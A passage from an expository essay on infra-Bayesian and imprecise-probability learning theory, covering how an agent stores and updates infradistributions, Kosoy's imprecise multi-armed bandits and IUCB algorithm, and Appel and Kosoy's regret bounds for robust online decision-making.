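Aryal and colleagues avoided these difficulties by building their agent for problems in which no state carries over between rounds. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many a-measures, but their program stores only its extremal minimal points. A point is minimal if reducing its weight or its constant would take it out of the set. For any payoff, every other point gives a value at least as high as some minimal point does, so the agent can ignore the other points. A minimal point is extremal if it isn't an average of other minimal points. The stored points are like the corners of a polygon, which are enough to reconstruct the whole shape.

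Updating doesn't add to the list. The raw update is linear, so it takes straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners, and the program can simply update the points it has. Nor does the record of the past grow with each round. For each arm of a bandit, the program keeps the number of pulls $N$ and the number of rewards $R$. If a stored measure gives weight $c_i$ to a payout rate of $p_i$, the probability of a particular history on that arm is

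$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i^{R}(1-p_i)^{N-R}$$

To choose a policy, the agent tries every candidate on a grid and keeps the one with the highest lower expectation. This takes little computation for two arms, where steps of 0.1 give 11 policies, but five arms give 1,001 policies and ten give 92,378. The linear program would avoid the grid in an ordinary bandit, but not in every problem with a predictor. In Death in Damascus, the chance of meeting Death in a city is the agent's probability of going there multiplied by Death's probability of predicting that city, which also depends on the agent's policy. The expected payoff therefore contains squares of the agent's probabilities and is not linear, but a fine enough grid still works.

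Mixing hypotheses can make the list of stored points explode. To form a classical mixture, we take one a-measure from each hypothesis and average them using the prior weights. If there are ten hypotheses with three extremal points each, there are

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

ways to do this, and all of them may be corners of the mixture. An eleventh hypothesis would triple the number. A program that stores the mixture as one list may therefore have to check 59,049 points to evaluate one policy.

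It doesn't need to. The worst point in each hypothesis can be found without looking at the others, so

$$\underline{E}[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i \min_{j=1,2,3}\big(\lambda_{ij}E_{\mu_{ij}}[f] + b_{ij}\big)$$

which needs only 30 evaluations. An eleventh hypothesis would add three. The saving survives updating, because the agent can update each hypothesis separately and then adjust the weights. It also carries over to the linear program for a single decision. If each hypothesis gets its own guarantee $v_i$, the agent maximises $\sum_i w_i v_i$ subject to 30 constraints.

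But the shortcut speeds up only evaluation. In a problem with many steps, the agent can calculate the best policy under each of the ten hypotheses, but it needs a single policy that does well on their weighted sum, and that policy may differ from all ten. A Bayesian with ten precise hypotheses has the same difficulty. The shortcut also helps less when a single hypothesis has too many corners. A robust decision process with 20 states and three possible sets of transition probabilities in each has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. If the process is rectangular, the agent can evaluate it state by state, but otherwise evaluation may be infeasible.

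The sum is also wrong if the hypotheses share an unknown. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent receives Ellsberg's bet C or bet D on the same urn. Adding half of each bet's worst case gives $20 + $20 = $40, but the true guarantee is $50, as it was when the agent tossed the coin itself. Similarly, if ten hypotheses about a negotiation all depend on the same stranger's temper, assuming the worst temper separately for each one makes the agent too cautious.

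Aryal and colleagues limited their program to finitely many outcomes, non-negative weights and small numbers of hypotheses. They leave for future work continuous states, large hypothesis classes, decisions with several steps, and function approximation, which means using something like a neural network in place of exact tables. They add that their regret bounds remain linear, so the agent's total shortfall can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

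Whether that is a failure depends on the benchmark. In the interval bandit, the agent can keep earning less than the better arm would, without ever improving. But on average it earns at least as much as someone who knew only the allowed ranges could guarantee, so it has no regret against that benchmark.

### Learning which guarantees to trust

Kosoy uses the second kind of benchmark in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. On each round the agent chooses an arm $x$ and sees an outcome. A hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible but not which is true. The outcome can come from any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the distribution can change from round to round in response to everything that has happened. The regret after $N$ rounds is

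$$N \max_x \underline{E}_{h(x)}[r] \;-\; \min_{\nu}\, E_\nu\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big]$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all the ways the environment could behave consistently with $h$. As in the definition of learnability, the benchmark is the best guarantee available to someone who knew the credal sets.

Most work on bandits uses other benchmarks. In a stochastic bandit, where each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, the benchmark is the arm with the highest average reward. In an adversarial bandit, where rewards can change arbitrarily, it is the single arm whose actual rewards had the highest total. Kosoy accepts a weaker benchmark in order to assume less about the environment.

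One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road is fixed but unknown, and so is the average total for the beach and the cinema. How residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable, and may depend on the films, the weather and the lights themselves. The daily results have no fixed distribution, and a small change in the lights could produce a large change in traffic, so neither standard theory applies. In the worst case, all the beach and cinema traffic takes whichever road has the longer wait. The city can still learn the two averages and find the settings that do best in that case.

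Her algorithm, called IUCB, repeats four steps:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out.
2. Find the one that promises the highest guarantee.
3. Pull its best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that fit this average too poorly, and start again.

Like the players in the haggling proposal, the agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic in choosing which one to try. If the chosen hypothesis predicts well, the agent earns about what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. If it predicts badly, the agent can narrow the set of possible hypotheses. Haggling players drop a hypothesis after one contradiction, but IUCB needs a statistical test because its hypotheses involve probabilities. In the simplest case, each round of narrowing removes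 at least 13.5% of the remaining set's volume, so the agent can't be misled many times.

Kosoy proves that, for the right settings of the algorithm, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R}{\sigma}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $N$. Here $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses and $D_W$ is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the outcomes. The other two quantities describe the geometry. $R$ is the size of the largest hypothesis in a suitable scale, and $\sigma$ is small when the outcomes a hypothesis allows meet the edge of the space of possible outcomes at a shallow angle. The number of arms doesn't appear, so there can be infinitely many. Total regret grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so regret per round falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many rounds. If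 every misleading hypothesis differs from the truth by some minimum gap in what it predicts, regret grows only as the logarithm of $N$.

The bound requires hypotheses that state equations, such as "beach and cinema trips average 1,000 a day in total". Many natural beliefs about other people are inequalities, such as "this tenant will pay at least nine months in ten". Kosoy constructs a family of bandits that approaches the inequality form, in which regret grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. When $D$ is 21, this rate is $N^{0.9}$. At that rate, cutting regret per round to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. A short list of inequalities can still be easy to learn, as it was when the agent bet on another agent's bits. Learning becomes hard when the inequalities form a continuous range in many dimensions.

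### Fewer observations, more computing

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to hypotheses of almost any form. They keep the same benchmark. They don't use the best action in hindsight because, in some robust decision processes, regret against it grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, so no learner could do well by that standard. Their benchmark still rewards an agent for exploiting a harmless environment if one of the agent's hypotheses describes that environment.

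Their method separates prediction from decision. On each round, an estimator produces a prediction $\hat M$ of what each action will lead to. The agent then chooses a probability $p$ for each action by weighing possible regret against possible information. One version of the quantity that it minimises is

$$\max_{M}\Big(\max_{a'} f^{M}(a') - E_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\hat M}(a)\big] - k\,E_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big)$$

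Here $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $M$, and $D$ is the distance from the predicted distribution to the nearest one that $M$ allows. The first two terms are the regret if $M$ is true and the rewards are as predicted. The last term, weighted by $k$, lowers the total for actions that would expose a conflict between $M$ and the prediction. The smallest achievable value is called a decision-estimation coefficient. The agent can learn the hypotheses if a closely related coefficient shrinks fast enough as predictions improve and the estimator's errors stay small enough. If that coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to a power below 1.

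The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, who bets against the market's prediction whenever the hypothesis rules it out. The market chooses its prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the prediction kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis would keep winning until it had more than the total wealth, which is impossible. Predictions must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Without it, the market could predict a reward of 0.9 forever when the true reward was 0.8 and the hypothesis required only a reward of at least 0.7.

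The market needs little data. With probability $1-\delta$, its total squared error is at most $\ln(2n/\delta)$ for $n$ hypotheses. When $\delta$ is 0.01, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million. But the market has one bettor per hypothesis, so going from a thousand hypotheses to a million multiplies the computation in each round by about 1,000.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to Kosoy's bandits and reduce the factor $D_Z^2$ in her bound to $D_Z$. They also apply it to robust decision processes that restart after every episode. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, regret is at most of the order of

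$$\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, provided that the rewards in an episode meet a condition that roughly limits their total to 1. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With the earlier bound, regret per episode takes 1,000 times as many episodes to fall to a tenth, and with the new one it takes 100 times as many. However, their algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match it. One earlier algorithm does combine polynomial running time with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, but the learner has to see what its opponent did. Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purposes, since the opponent often stands for unknown features of the world.

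| Problem | Regret measured against | Growth of regret | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bandit with a short list of arms | Arm with the highest average | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |
| Kosoy's imprecise bandits | Best guarantee if the credal sets were known | $\sqrt{T}$, or $\ln T$ with a gap | Not established |
| Episodic robust decision process (Appel and Kosoy) | Best guarantee of any policy if the process were known | $\sqrt{T}$ | Not known |
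| Zero-sum game in which the opponent's moves are visible | Value of the game | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |

### Many agents, long horizons and large hypothesis classes

All these guarantees are for a single learner that treats other agents as part of its environment. Appel and Kosoy's bound therefore doesn't depend on how many moves the other agents have, which is an advantage, but it does depend on the number of states. If ten other agents can each be in one of three positions and all the positions matter, there are 59,049 states. Since the learner can lose at most about 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $H^2S^3A$. With ten steps, three actions and ten states, that is 300,000 episodes, and with 59,049 states it is about 60 quadrillion. The agent might learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

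Groups can also do badly while meeting the benchmark. If two hunters in the repeated stag hunt always catch hares, each gets 3, the most it can guarantee, so neither necessarily has any regret, although both could get 4 by hunting stag. A hypothesis that the partner usually hunts stag would raise the benchmark, but it may not be true of either hunter while both are still learning. For players who learn at the same time, there are only conjectures like those about haggling.

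Doubling the number of steps in an episode quadruples the number of episodes needed before the bound becomes useful. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts afresh, so a mistake can harm the agent only until the episode ends. It therefore doesn't cover a single long interaction in which an agent can permanently lose a neighbour's trust.

For large hypothesis classes, the main obstacle is computing time. The market's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy can also handle some infinite classes by replacing each class with a finite sample of hypotheses, each widened to cover its neighbours. But the sample may be enormous, and on every round the agent has to search all the remaining hypotheses for the one that would cause the most regret.

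These obstacles underlie a dispute about whether the theory could guide large learned systems, such as neural networks. Supporters point out that imprecise hypotheses don't require a full model of the world. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that has fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only sets of probabilities for what people will do. Sceptics reply that a large network contains no list of credal sets to update. They say designers could train several networks and trust the lowest of their predictions, but that this requires no knowledge of a-measures and would use nothing from the theory beyond its general pessimism.

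Present evidence favours the sceptics, since the only working agent described here chooses between two arms or two boxes. But general pessimism would leave out much of what the theory recommends. Taking the lowest of several networks' predictions amounts to a Knightian mixture, which made the agent in the trap bandit give up most of its reward in safe worlds. Under the theory, the system would instead weight the networks and reduce the weight of those whose guarantees failed. It would also track what it would have received in situations that didn't arise. Nobody has yet shown how to do this in a large network with a practical amount of computation.
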